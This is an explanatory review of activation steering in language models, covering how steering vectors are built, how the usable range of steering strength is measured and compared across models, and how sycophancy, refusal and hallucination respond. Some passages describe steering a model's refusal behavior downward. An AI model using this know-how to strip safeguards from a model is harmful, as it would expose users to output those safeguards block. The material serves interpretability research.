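# How the usable range of steering strength varies between behaviors and language models

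## Steering vectors, coefficients and the usable window

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it or rewording the prompt. An experimenter picks a behavior, such as flattering the user or refusing requests, finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that goes with it, and adds some multiple of that direction to those numbers as the model writes. A multiple that is too small has no visible effect, while one that is too large stops the model from producing sensible text. For many behaviors there is a range in between where the behavior changes and the text stays readable, but the range can be wide or narrow, and sometimes it does not exist.

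### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design. Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, has 32 layers and passes a vector of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer at each token position.

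Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

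Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so a vector added at layer 13 remains in the input to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between token positions, can also carry the effect to later tokens. An addition at one layer can therefore change a whole answer. Steering can also do damage because the layers have no other channel, so grammar, topic and factual recall all pass through the same vector that the experimenter is changing.

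### Building the vector and applying it

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced the method in its present form in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023) and called it activation addition. They ran a model on a pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient" and added it to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model responded to a different prompt. When that prompt was "I hate you because", the steered model continued it with a declaration of love.

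One pair of prompts gives a noisy direction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead, and their version, contrastive activation addition (CAA), has become a standard baseline. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The experimenter feeds in the question twice, once ending in the letter that matches the behavior (here, accepting correction) and once ending in the other letter, and records the residual stream at the letter both times. The steering vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

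$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here h⁺ is the residual stream for the matching answer and h⁻ is the residual stream for the opposite answer. The two prompts in a pair differ only in their last letter, so the subtraction removes most of the question's content. Averaging over the pairs also removes the difference between the letters "A" and "B", if each letter is the matching answer about equally often. The resulting vector should therefore mostly represent the behavior.

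Applying the vector takes one line:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The coefficient α sets the strength and direction of steering. A positive α pushes the model toward the behavior, a negative α pushes it away, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In one of their examples, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector, Llama 2 7B's output describes this as a great idea at α = 2 and does not recommend the diet at α = −2.

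Papers also call α the multiplier, the scale or the steering strength. Some researchers also obtain v by training a classifier to separate examples with and without the behavior and using its weights. Others take a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into recognizable features. The formula h' = h + αv is the same in each case.

### One behavior as the coefficient rises

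Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tested a single steering direction at strengths ranging from no effect to collapse. He added the direction, taken from a sparse autoencoder, at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to make the model bring up the Eiffel Tower whatever the user asked. A second language model rated the answers to 50 prompts.

At low coefficients, the answers were about the same as the unsteered model's. Once the added vector reached roughly half the usual length of the residual stream at that layer, the model began to mention the tower, and the ratings for fluency and for following the instruction dropped quite abruptly. At even higher coefficients, the model stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings like "E E E E E". The best coefficient was still a compromise, with answers scoring about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0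 for fluency, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

The transition also came at different coefficients for different prompts. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11, so neither coefficient worked for both prompts.

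In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) name three outcomes of steering. An answer is under-steered if the behavior does not appear, successful if it shows the behavior and still addresses the prompt coherently, and over-steered if it no longer addresses the prompt coherently. In their example, they steer a model to use emojis when answering "What is machine learning?" The under-steered answer is an ordinary definition, the successful one is the same definition with emojis, and the over-steered one is an unbroken row of emojis.

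A measurement that checks only for the behavior would count the row of emojis as a success, because it contains emojis. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in safety work, where automated classifiers can count repeated phrases or runs of punctuation as successful steering. Any evaluation of steering therefore also needs to measure whether the text is still coherent.

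### Why success traces an inverted U

Fan and colleagues steered three small models toward 150 target concepts on 50 prompts, using two methods of building the vector, and had a language model label about 1.4 million answers. They excluded cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept. For every model and both kinds of vector, increasing α steadily reduced the share of under-steered answers and raised the share of over-steered ones. The share of successes rose and then fell.

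This shape follows from the labels. Every answer gets exactly one of the three, so

$$\text{success}(\alpha) = 1 - \text{under}(\alpha) - \text{over}(\alpha)$$

As steering strength increases, success rises while under-steering falls faster than over-steering grows, and it peaks where the two rates are equal. The peak is high and broad if over-steering begins only after under-steering has gone, but low if the two overlap, because some answers then break down before others have changed at all.

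In Fan and colleagues' pooled results, the success rate stays low at every coefficient, probably in part because of the pooling. If one prompt works only at 8 and another only at 11, both can be steered, but their average success rate never exceeds 50%. Individual prompts can therefore have decent usable ranges even when the average is low at every coefficient, although any one fixed coefficient will work for few of them.

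The arithmetic doesn't explain why over-steering has to arrive. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that it does for very large coefficients. Transformers normalize the residual stream before reading it, which removes its overall length and keeps its direction. Write LN for the normalization. Then, for positive α,

$$\mathrm{LN}(h + \alpha v) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\tfrac{h}{\alpha} + v\right)$$

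up to a tiny constant that implementations add for numerical stability. As α grows, h/α shrinks toward nothing, and h is where the prompt was. The later layers cannot restore it, since they too read a normalized input and can only write back a bounded amount. In the limit the next-token scores depend on the steering vector alone and are the same for every prompt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues pushed models to α = 200 with a vector for joy, the likeliest next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", with the model's reply reduced to a few favored words.

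Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyze small coefficients, using a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and training has been perfect. Near α = 0, cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rises in proportion to α², whereas the probability of the target concept generally changes in proportion to α. A small coefficient can therefore produce some of the target behavior while barely worsening the model's predictions. This is a decent explanation of why a usable range tends to exist. They acknowledge that the assumptions are unrealistic, but cross-entropy followed the same bowl-shaped curve near zero in all the language models they tested.

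Studies disagree about whether the target concept eventually weakens as α grows. In the simplified model, its total probability rises with α and then levels off. The experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly agree, with exceptions in which punctuation displaced the concept's words. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at coefficients from 1 to 20. The trait score peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The scoring may explain the difference. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked a judge whether the concept was present, while Bas and Novak asked for a grade from 0 to 100 on how well the response exhibited the trait. A string of loosely related words can pass the first test and do badly on the second. The disagreement matters little for choosing a coefficient,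 because the text has usually already degraded by the time the trait score falls.

### The usable window

An inverted U has no natural boundaries, so someone has to decide how much change is enough and how much damage is too much. Let B(α) be a score for the behavior and Q(α) a score for output quality, both averaged over a set of prompts. Fix a minimum gain g and a maximum loss ε. The usable window is the set of coefficients that meet both conditions:

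$$B(\alpha) - B(0) \ge g \quad\text{and}\quad Q(0) - Q(\alpha) \le \varepsilon$$

The lower edge is the smallest coefficient that moves the behavior by g. The upper edge is the largest coefficient that keeps the quality loss within ε. The model is under-steered below the lower edge and over-steered above the upper edge. When the lower edge is below the upper edge, the window is normally everything between them. If the behavior score falls again before quality fails, the window ends sooner, because it includes only coefficients that meet both conditions. Steering away from a behavior uses negative coefficients and has its own window, which may not mirror the positive one.

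The following invented numbers describe three behaviors in one imaginary model, each at six coefficients. Each cell gives the gain in the behavior and then the loss in quality, both in points out of 100. The experimenter wants a gain of at least 20 and will accept a loss of at most 5.

| Coefficient | Cheerful tone | Adding warnings | Answering in rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
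| 2 | 24 / 0 | 9 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| 3 | 41 / 1 | 16 / 2 | 7 / 8 |
| 4 | 55 / 3 | 27 / 4 | 12 / 17 |
| 5 | 60 / 5 | 35 / 9 | 22 / 34 |
| 6 | 48 / 14 | 20 / 25 | 15 / 60 |
| **Usable window** | **2 to 5** | **4 only** | **none** |

Cheerfulness has a wide window, so even a carelessly chosen coefficient would probably fall inside it. Warnings have a narrow window, because a coefficient of 3 is too weak and 5 already damages the text too much. Rhyme has no usable window, because the vector needs a coefficient of at least 5 to have enough effect but damages the text too much above 2. The vector does steer toward rhyme, with a gain of 22 points at a coefficient of 5, but it wrecks the text at that strength.

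The usable window also depends on how much gain the experimenter requires and how much loss they tolerate. If they tolerated a loss of 10 points, the window for warnings would grow to include a coefficient of 5, but rhyme would still have no window. If a gain of 3 points were enough, rhyme would have a window at a coefficient of 2. A claim that a behavior has no window is therefore incomplete unless it states both thresholds.

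A window can also be missing because no coefficient tried changes the behavior enough. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a similar case for sparse-autoencoder features. At a late layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, 54 features reached the study's threshold for a change in behavior, but most needed coefficients beyond the range tested. The lower edge is then unknown, and a wider sweep might find it above or below the upper edge.

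In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) selects the coefficient with the largest behavioral gain among those that keep the loss on benchmark tests within a set limit. The candidates always include α = 0, so the procedure leaves the model unsteered when no other coefficient improves the behavior within that limit. This is a sensible default that many steering experiments lack. A search that must return a nonzero coefficient will return one even for a behavior like rhyme, where no such coefficient is useful within the limit.

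Real windows vary about as much as the invented ones. Fan and colleagues found that some concepts go from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of α, while others change gradually. The position and width of the successful range differed between concepts, and the coefficients that worked also differed between models. Some of this variation comes only from the length of v. Doubling that length halves every coefficient in the table, so cheerfulness would have a window from 1 to 2.5 with no change in what the model does.

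Once steering strengths are in the same units, two differences remain to be explained. Within a model, steering changes some behaviors long before text quality drops, but changes others only after the text has become incoherent. Between models, the same behavior, steered with a vector built by the same method, can have a wide usable window in one model and a narrow one, or none, in another.

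## Measuring a window so that it can be compared

Two experimenters can report different windows for the same model and steering vector because they picked different layers, tested different coefficients or judged quality differently. Drug researchers have a similar problem in dose-finding trials. *LORDs* (2025) explains that the "therapeutic window" in these trials runs from the minimum effective dose to the maximum tolerated dose, and that it can be empty. Both ends depend on what the researchers count as effective and tolerable, so they need to define these terms before they see the data.

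### Running the sweep

The experimenter begins by choosing a layer. Raj did this separately for seven behaviors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj first steered every layer at α = −1 and α = 1 and found the layer with the largest gap between the two behavior scores. Raj then tested the nine layers around it at coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, added each layer's best gain from positive steering to its best gain from negative steering, and kept the layer with the largest total.

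Raj looked at benchmark scores only after choosing the layer. This is simple, but it could miss a nearby layer with a wider window, where steering has a slightly smaller effect but does much less damage. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Your LLM, Your Style* by choosing the layer and the coefficients together. They steered seven models along 20 behavioral styles, such as being organized or taking risks.

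Using the same relative depth in every model is riskier. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, first steered five Qwen3 models two-thirds of the way through their layers. When they instead chose the layer by performance on held-out concepts, it was about four-fifths of the way through in every model, so the results at two-thirds depth probably understated what steering could do.

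The sweep of coefficients should cover both signs and extend past both edges of the window. If quality is still acceptable at the largest coefficient tested, the upper edge is known only to be at least that large, which statisticians call a censored value. For Qwen2.5 32B, Liu and colleagues selected coefficients of −100 and 150, the lowest and highest they tried. They might have selected more extreme ones from a wider sweep.

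Censoring also distorts averages. *Look Before You Steer* gives a mean lower edge of 4.83 for the late layer described earlier, where only 54 of 100 features reached the threshold. That mean can include only those 54 features, so the average for all 100 is higher.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, proposes a minimum standard for a sweep. The sweep should include at least five coefficients, with the largest at least four times the smallest, and the effect should reach half its maximum between those two. Pinto checked 25 earlier sweeps against this standard, and one met it.

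Fitting a smooth curve can help locate an edge between two tested coefficients, but the fit should exclude coefficients at which the text has collapsed. Pinto compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, which are models that use tools over several turns. In an OLMo 2 7B agent, the effect rose to 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where the outputs were incoherent. The fitted curve came out upside down and implied that the agent needed a coefficient about 20 higher than in chat. Reading the data directly gave a coefficient about 4 lower than in chat, and Pinto excluded the case.

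### Scoring behavior and quality

Many studies score behavior with two-option questions. Raj takes the model's scores for the two answers, z⁺ for the one that matches the behavior and z⁻ for the other, converts them to a probability, and averages over N questions:

$$B(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{z_i^+}}{e^{z_i^+}+e^{z_i^-}}$$

This measure picks up small shifts before any answer changes, but a steering vector can also push the model toward a particular letter, regardless of which answer it labels. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes this in SmolLM3 3B, where steering every token position moved the model strongly toward the same letter on every question. The unsteered model was already near the maximum score, and each letter was the matching answer equally often, so both positive and negative steering lowered the score. The push toward one letter disappeared when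 the experimenters steered only the model's own turn.

Asking each question in both answer orders is an easy safeguard against position bias. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) does this for 300 philosophy questions because Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias toward option A.

Free-form answers avoid the letter problem but need a judge, usually another language model, and judges make mistakes. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B toward "evil", their judge counted answers with words like "cold" or "sad" as evil. An error like this makes the measured lower edge too small.

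Text quality needs to be scored separately from the steered behavior. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports judged sycophancy, judged coherence, and perplexity at each strength, with perplexity measuring how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model. Readers can apply any threshold to scores reported this way.

Other ways of reporting results hide the window. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tests each concept with five questions at several coefficients and keeps the best score for each question. A concept can therefore get a perfect score even if every question needed a different coefficient. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, report the largest effect among strengths where fluency and adherence to the prompt both exceed 85%. That rules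 out broken text, but a single best score doesn't show how many strengths would have worked.

The quality tests also need to cover what the user cares about. Raj chose coefficients to limit losses on three benchmarks to 3 points, but at those coefficients accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by about 10 points on average.

### Thresholds and sampling error

The experimenter should fix the minimum gain g and the maximum loss ε before looking at the curves, because someone who has seen the curves can easily choose thresholds that give a favorite behavior a wide window.

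The edges also need confidence intervals, because both scores come from a limited number of questions. Raj uses a paired bootstrap, which draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the change from the unsteered model. This is done 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each question's steered and unsteered answers stay together, so differences in difficulty between questions mostly cancel.

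Sampling error matters a lot when the allowed loss is small. Suppose a benchmark has 1,500 questions, as two of Raj's do, and steering changes whether the answer is correct on 8% of them, with as many improvements as losses. Accuracy has not changed at all. The standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08}{1500}} \approx 0.0073$$

or 0.73 percentage points, so the lower end of the 95% interval is about 1.4 points below zero. A rule that requires this lower end to stay within 1 point would reject the coefficient, although a 3-point rule would accept it. Raj acknowledges that sampling error may explain some of the failures at the strictest limit. With 1,500 questions, a 1-point limit tests the sample size nearly as much as the steering.

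### Three definitions of a usable coefficient

Raj calls the first definition a behavior-capability frontier. It protects three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU for academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science questions, and HellaSwag for choosing a sensible continuation of a text. Let ΔA_k(α) be the change in accuracy on benchmark k, and LCB its lower 95% confidence bound. The capability margin is the worst of the three bounds:

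$$C(\alpha) = \min_k \ \mathrm{LCB}\left[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\right]$$

A coefficient is allowed if

$$C(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

where ε, the capability budget, is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj's rule of taking the allowed coefficient with the largest gain gives an upper limit on steering and one operating point, but no lower edge, since any gain above zero will do. Adding a minimum gain g turns the allowed set into a usable window.

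The budget strongly affects whether a useful nonzero coefficient exists. Of Raj's 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction, all had one with a 5-point budget, 55 with a 3-point budget, and 24 with a 1-point budget.

Liu and colleagues define a "clean directional range" instead. Their model reads about a situation and picks one of two ways to act. A program then sorts each answer into A, B or unknown, where unknown means that it could not find a choice. Let A(α) be the share of all answers that choose A, with unknown answers included in the total. The range is

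$$S = \max_{\alpha_- < 0 < \alpha_+} \left[A(\alpha_+) - A(\alpha_-)\right]$$

where the maximum covers only intervals in which both the average and the highest unknown rate are below 1%. S measures how far the behavior can move between the two ends, in percentage points. It is not the width of the interval in coefficients, although the interval that produces it can be reported too.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 situations per coefficient, so for a single behavior one unknown answer is already 5%, and the 1% limit allows none. When they pool all 20 behaviors, each coefficient has 400 answers and the limit allows three unknown ones. This limit does not catch an answer that states its choice in the first line and then repeats itself for a page. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second limit for their final settings, which allows at most 5% of answers to loop. An answer loops if it has at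 least 30 words and fewer than a quarter of them are distinct.

Another definition uses the judge's three-way label from Fan and colleagues and counts a coefficient as usable if the share of successful answers reaches a chosen minimum. To be labeled successful, an answer must both show the behavior and be fluent. The other two definitions score behavior and quality on different tasks or as separate averages, so half the answers could show the behavior in broken text while the other half are fluent but unchanged.

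The label is reliable only if the judge is, but the checks so far are encouraging. In Fan and colleagues' study, the judge's agreement with human annotators on 600 answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses a similar set of labels (normal, target concept and corrupted), and its judge matched a human annotator 94% of the time.

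The invented sweep below shows how much the definition of the window matters. The experimenter requires the model to choose the behavior at least 20 points more often or, by the judge's label, to succeed at least 40% of the time.

| Coefficient | Chooses the behavior | Capability margin, points | Unknown answers | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12% | −2.4 | 0.2% | not scored |
| 0 | 30% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0% |
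| 2 | 44% | −0.8 | 0.0% | 14% |
| 4 | 58% | −2.1 | 0.1% | 42% |
| 6 | 71% | −4.6 | 0.3% | 55% |
| 8 | 80% | −9.5 | 0.8% | 36% |
| 10 | 74% | −21.0 | 6.0% | 8% |

With a 3-point capability budget, the positive window contains only the coefficient 4. With a 5-point budget, it contains 4 and 6. With a 1-point budget, it is empty, because the only positive coefficient allowed is 2, and its 14-point gain is too small to qualify. The unknown-answer rule gives a window from 4 to 8 and a clean directional range of 68 points between −4 and 8. The judge's label gives a window from 4 to 6, or only 6 if the experimenter requires 50% success.

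Two papers may report windows of different widths without contradicting each other if they define the window differently. Comparisons between behaviors or models are therefore safest within a single study that used one definition throughout.

### Why equal coefficients are not equal pushes

Even with one definition, coefficients from different models are in different units. Steering adds αv to the residual stream, so the size of this addition depends on the length of v as well as on α. Its effect also depends on the length of the residual stream vector, and both lengths vary.

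Vector length depends partly on how the experimenter built the vector. In two of Fan and colleagues' three models, vectors taken from a classifier's weights needed coefficients about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors. In the third model, Llama 3.2 3B, the classifier vectors needed coefficients over 20 times smaller than in the other two. This doesn't mean that Llama is 20 times easier to steer, because the coefficient needed also depends on the vector's length.

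Some experimenters rescale every steering vector to length 1, which removes one source of variation but not the variation in the residual stream's length. Liu and colleagues did this, and the positive coefficients they selected still ranged from 3 in Llama 3.1 8B to 160 in Gemma 2 9B. Leaving the vectors at their natural length doesn't make coefficients comparable either. Across Wu and colleagues' Qwen3 models, the vectors' natural length ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual stream's length, which helped produce a false trend with model size.

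### Relative strength

Relative strength corrects for both lengths. Let m be the length of the added vector at α = 1, and let r be the average length of the unsteered residual stream at the same layer. At coefficient α, the added vector has length |α|m. Dividing by r gives

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{r} = |\alpha|\,\frac{m}{r}$$

At η = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the stream, and at η = 1 it is equally long. Rescaling v does not change η for a given added vector. To carry a strength over to another model, an experimenter can keep η the same and set α = ηr/m, using the new model's r and m.

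Dividing by r makes sense because, with the normalization described earlier, the next layer responds to the size of the push relative to the stream, not to the push's absolute size.

Before steering, Raj rescales every behavior vector at a layer to the average length of the seven behavior vectors there, so m is that average. The same coefficient then gives the same η for every behavior steered at that layer. Not all behaviors use the same layer, so Raj reports η as well as α.

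The same η can correspond to very different values of α in different models. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) describes steering moral reasoning in a Qwen model and a Llama model with vectors of length 1. In the Qwen model, the stream had a length of about 430 at layer 10 and α was 60, so η was 60/430, or about 0.14. In the Llama model, α = 2 gave the same η, which implies a stream length of about 14.

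| Model | Stream length r | η at α = 2 | η at α = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 430 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Llama | about 14 | 0.14 | 4.2 |

A coefficient of 60 is mild in the Qwen model, but in the Llama model it would add a vector four times as long as the stream. In Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment, text quality was already dropping abruptly when the added vector was about half as long as the stream, so that coefficient would almost certainly destroy the Llama model's output. A coefficient of 2, which steered the Llama model, would be far too weak for the Qwen model.

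*Rule vs. Consequence* attributes the Qwen model's long stream to quantization, which stores each weight in four bits, and gives a length of about 50 for unquantized models. A change this large would be surprising, because quantized weights are meant to approximate the originals closely. Whatever the cause, an experimenter should measure r in the exact version of the model they will steer.

The experiment had similar effects in both models at the same η, which the paper treats as evidence that the ratio is what matters. That fits the argument from normalization, but two models are a weak test. η measures only the size of a push, not its direction. When Raj replaced the behavior vectors with random vectors of the same length at 109 selected settings, the average gain in the probability of the matching answer fell from 0.124 to 0.001.

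Liu and colleagues instead divide the coefficient of their length-1 vector by the vector's original length, which is the length of the average difference between the two behaviors' activations. A value of 2 then means a push twice as long as that difference. After this conversion, the selected positive coefficients ran from 2.11 to 4.11, so they varied by a factor of about 2 rather than about 50.

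The narrow band may well be a property of the models, as Liu and colleagues take it to be, but not every sweep went high enough to find a much higher value. In the same unit, the positive sweeps stopped between about 3.5 and 7, and the value selected for Qwen2.5 32B was at the end of its sweep. Their unit also leaves out the length of the residual stream. They report that length only for Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 10.45, so α = 3 gives an η of about 0.29.

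### Which tokens to average

The formula for η treats r as one number, but the residual stream vector has its own length at each token. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much these lengths vary in seven models, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In the five instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the coefficient was 11% to 16% over generated tokens but 140% to 479% over all prompt tokens.

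The main cause is the first token of the prompt, where the residual stream vector is often much longer than at other tokens in these models. Suppose the vector has length 1,000 at the first token and length 10 at each of the other 99. The average is 19.9, almost double the typical length, so every η comes out about half as large as it should. With a prompt of only 20 tokens, the average rises to 59.5. Two experimenters could therefore report very different values of η for identical steering because one used shorter prompts.

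*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) has a related problem. It takes the steering direction from the last real token of each prompt but averages the stream's length over every position, including the padding added to make all prompts in a batch equally long. Its scale can therefore depend on which prompts shared a batch.

It is sensible to average activation lengths over the tokens that will receive the vector, leaving out padding and the first token. A single average is usually accurate enough for these tokens. In the eight models covered by *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), the lengths at the last token varied by at most 15% of their mean from the fourth layer onward. Gemma 2 9B is an exception in Aparin and Gaintseva's data, with a variation of 53% at the last prompt token and 21% over generated tokens. Xenos and colleagues instead scale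 the added vector to each token's own activation length, so every token gets the same η.

### Comparing widths with the edge ratio

Many papers report neither m nor r, so nobody can calculate η from them. Their windows can still be compared by dividing the upper edge by the lower edge:

$$R = \frac{\alpha_{\text{upper}}}{\alpha_{\text{lower}}}$$

If someone multiplies the steering vector by k, both edges shrink by the same factor and R does not change:

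$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{upper}}/k}{\alpha_{\text{lower}}/k} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{upper}}}{\alpha_{\text{lower}}}$$

The factor m/r cancels in the same way, so R is identical in α and in η. In the previous section's invented example, the window for a cheerful tone ran from 2 to 5, or from 1 to 2.5 with a vector twice as long. The difference between the edges falls from 3 to 1.5, but R is 2.5 in both cases. For negative coefficients, the same calculation works with absolute values.

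Pinto uses this idea to compare the coefficients at which steering reaches half its maximum effect in chat and in an agent. The agent's coefficient was 886 lower than the chat coefficient in Gemma 3 12B and 12.4 lower in one Qwen2.5 7B experiment. The two models' coefficients are on very different scales, so ratios allow a better comparison. The agent's coefficient was about 62% of the chat coefficient in Gemma and 63% in Qwen.

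R can also be calculated when there is no window, provided that the experimenter finds each edge separately. Rhyme needed a coefficient of 5 to change enough, but text quality held only up to 2, so R = 0.4. A value below 1 means that text quality fails at a lower coefficient than the behavior needs, and a lower value means a wider gap. Leaving such cases out of a comparison would make the average behavior look easier to steer than it is.

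The ratio does not show where the window is, so a window from η = 0.1 to 0.25 and one from 0.8 to 2 both have R = 2.5. The ratio also depends on the minimum gain g. If the behavior rises in proportion to α, halving g halves the lower edge and doubles R, with no change in the model. Taking the ratio therefore does not make windows comparable between studies that use different thresholds.

A coarse sweep makes R imprecise as well. The window for adding warnings contained only the coefficient 4, which gives R = 1. But the true lower edge could be between 3 and 4, and the true upper edge between 4 and 5, so R could be as high as about 1.7. Spacing the coefficients by a constant factor, as in 1, 1.4, 2 and 2.8, gives both edges the same relative precision. If the sweep stops before reaching the upper edge, the measured R is only a minimum.

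R also does not measure how much the behavior changes inside the window. One behavior might barely exceed the minimum gain throughout, while another reaches three times that gain. Measuring the effect at one shared coefficient does not solve this. In all five cases that Pinto could score, steering had a larger effect in the agent than in chat at one coefficient and a smaller effect at another. Comparing windows requires the full curves, or at least the largest gain within the window alongside R.

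### Angle and length as an alternative

Aparin and Gaintseva argue that a single strength conflates two changes. Adding a vector turns the residual stream toward the steering direction and also changes its length. They measure the turn by γ, the cosine of the angle between the steered stream and the steering direction. γ is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way.

For a steering vector of length 1 and a token whose stream has length r and starting cosine γ₀, the coefficient that produces a chosen γ is

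$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\gamma_0^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - \gamma_0\right)$$

If the stream starts at right angles to the vector, γ₀ is 0 and, for positive steering, the formula reduces to

$$\eta = \frac{\alpha}{r} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

In that case η and γ give the same information. But when the stream already leans toward or away from the behavior, the η needed to reach a given γ changes. Reaching γ = 0.5 takes η = 0.37 from a starting cosine of 0.2, but η = 0.77 from −0.2. Differences in starting cosine, which η doesn't measure, could cause some of the variation between prompts at a fixed coefficient.

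Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers on activations for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity to test whether the angle or the length of an activation carries a concept. The classifiers did about as well when every activation had the same length, but were close to chance when given only the length. So the behavior seems to depend on the angle.

The length affects quality instead, mainly under strong steering. Turning the stream to γ = 0.7 without changing its length raised perplexity on ordinary text to 152 times its unsteered value, and making the stream 20% longer cut this to 84 times. The model is unusable at either length. At γ = 0.3, the same change in length only moved perplexity from 1.71 to 1.69 times the unsteered value, so length probably has little effect on the window's upper edge under a strict quality limit.

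An angle scale would be especially valuable if it made usable ranges more alike across models. Aparin and Gaintseva reported average results for seven models and separate perplexity figures for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, though they did not measure windows. These figures come from rotating the residual stream without changing its length. The second column gives the η that would produce the same angle by addition if the stream started at right angles to the steering direction.

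| γ | Equivalent η | Average task gain, points | Perplexity ratio, seven models | Perplexity ratio, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 6.0 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 6.7 | 7.98 | 19.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 3.5 | 152 | 453 |

The same angle damages some models more than others. At γ = 0.5, perplexity rises more than twice as much in the 70B model as on average, even though the average includes that model. The upper edges could still be fairly close, because perplexity climbs steeply. If the limit were five times the unsteered perplexity, interpolating between the rows would put the upper edge at about γ = 0.44 on average and 0.38 for the 70B model.

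That is a rough estimate for one edge and one model. Without lower edges for each model, we can't tell whether windows are more alike when measured in angles than in η. Angles also can't improve much on η where streams start nearly perpendicular to the vector, because the two scales are then almost interchangeable.

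## How the window differs between behaviors

Comparing behaviors within one model partly avoids the problem of units, because the residual stream at a given layer has the same typical length whichever behavior the experimenter steers toward. However, the steering vectors can still differ in length, and the tests that score the behaviors can differ too. Few studies measure both edges of the window for more than one behavior, so most of the evidence comes from single coefficients that worked or from scores averaged over a whole sweep. Even so, the differences between behaviors are large. Broad traits and attitudes often respond at moderate coefficients, but usually no coefficient works when the output must have exact wording.

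### Sycophancy, refusal and hallucination in free text

Raj used two-option questions to choose coefficients for seven behaviors, then tested three of the behaviors in free text. Each of the four models answered 24 open-ended prompts per behavior with negative steering, without steering and with positive steering. The steered answers used the coefficients selected under a 3-point capability budget. A judge model graded how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 4, without information about which answers were steered.

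| Behavior | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

On average, the chosen coefficients shift sycophancy in the intended direction on both sides of zero. The decrease with negative coefficients (0.94) is about twice the increase with positive ones (0.48), so an experimenter who required a change of half a point would accept only the negative coefficients. These scores cover only one coefficient per side in each model, so they don't show how wide either window is.

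Steering works on refusal in only one direction. Negative steering lowers the score by 0.37, but positive steering, which should raise it, leaves it slightly below the unsteered level. The unsteered score was 2.62 out of 4, so it had room to rise. The positive coefficients chosen on two-option questions are therefore outside the free-text window for refusal, at least on average. The window might start at a higher coefficient or might not exist, and finding out would require testing a range of coefficients in free text.

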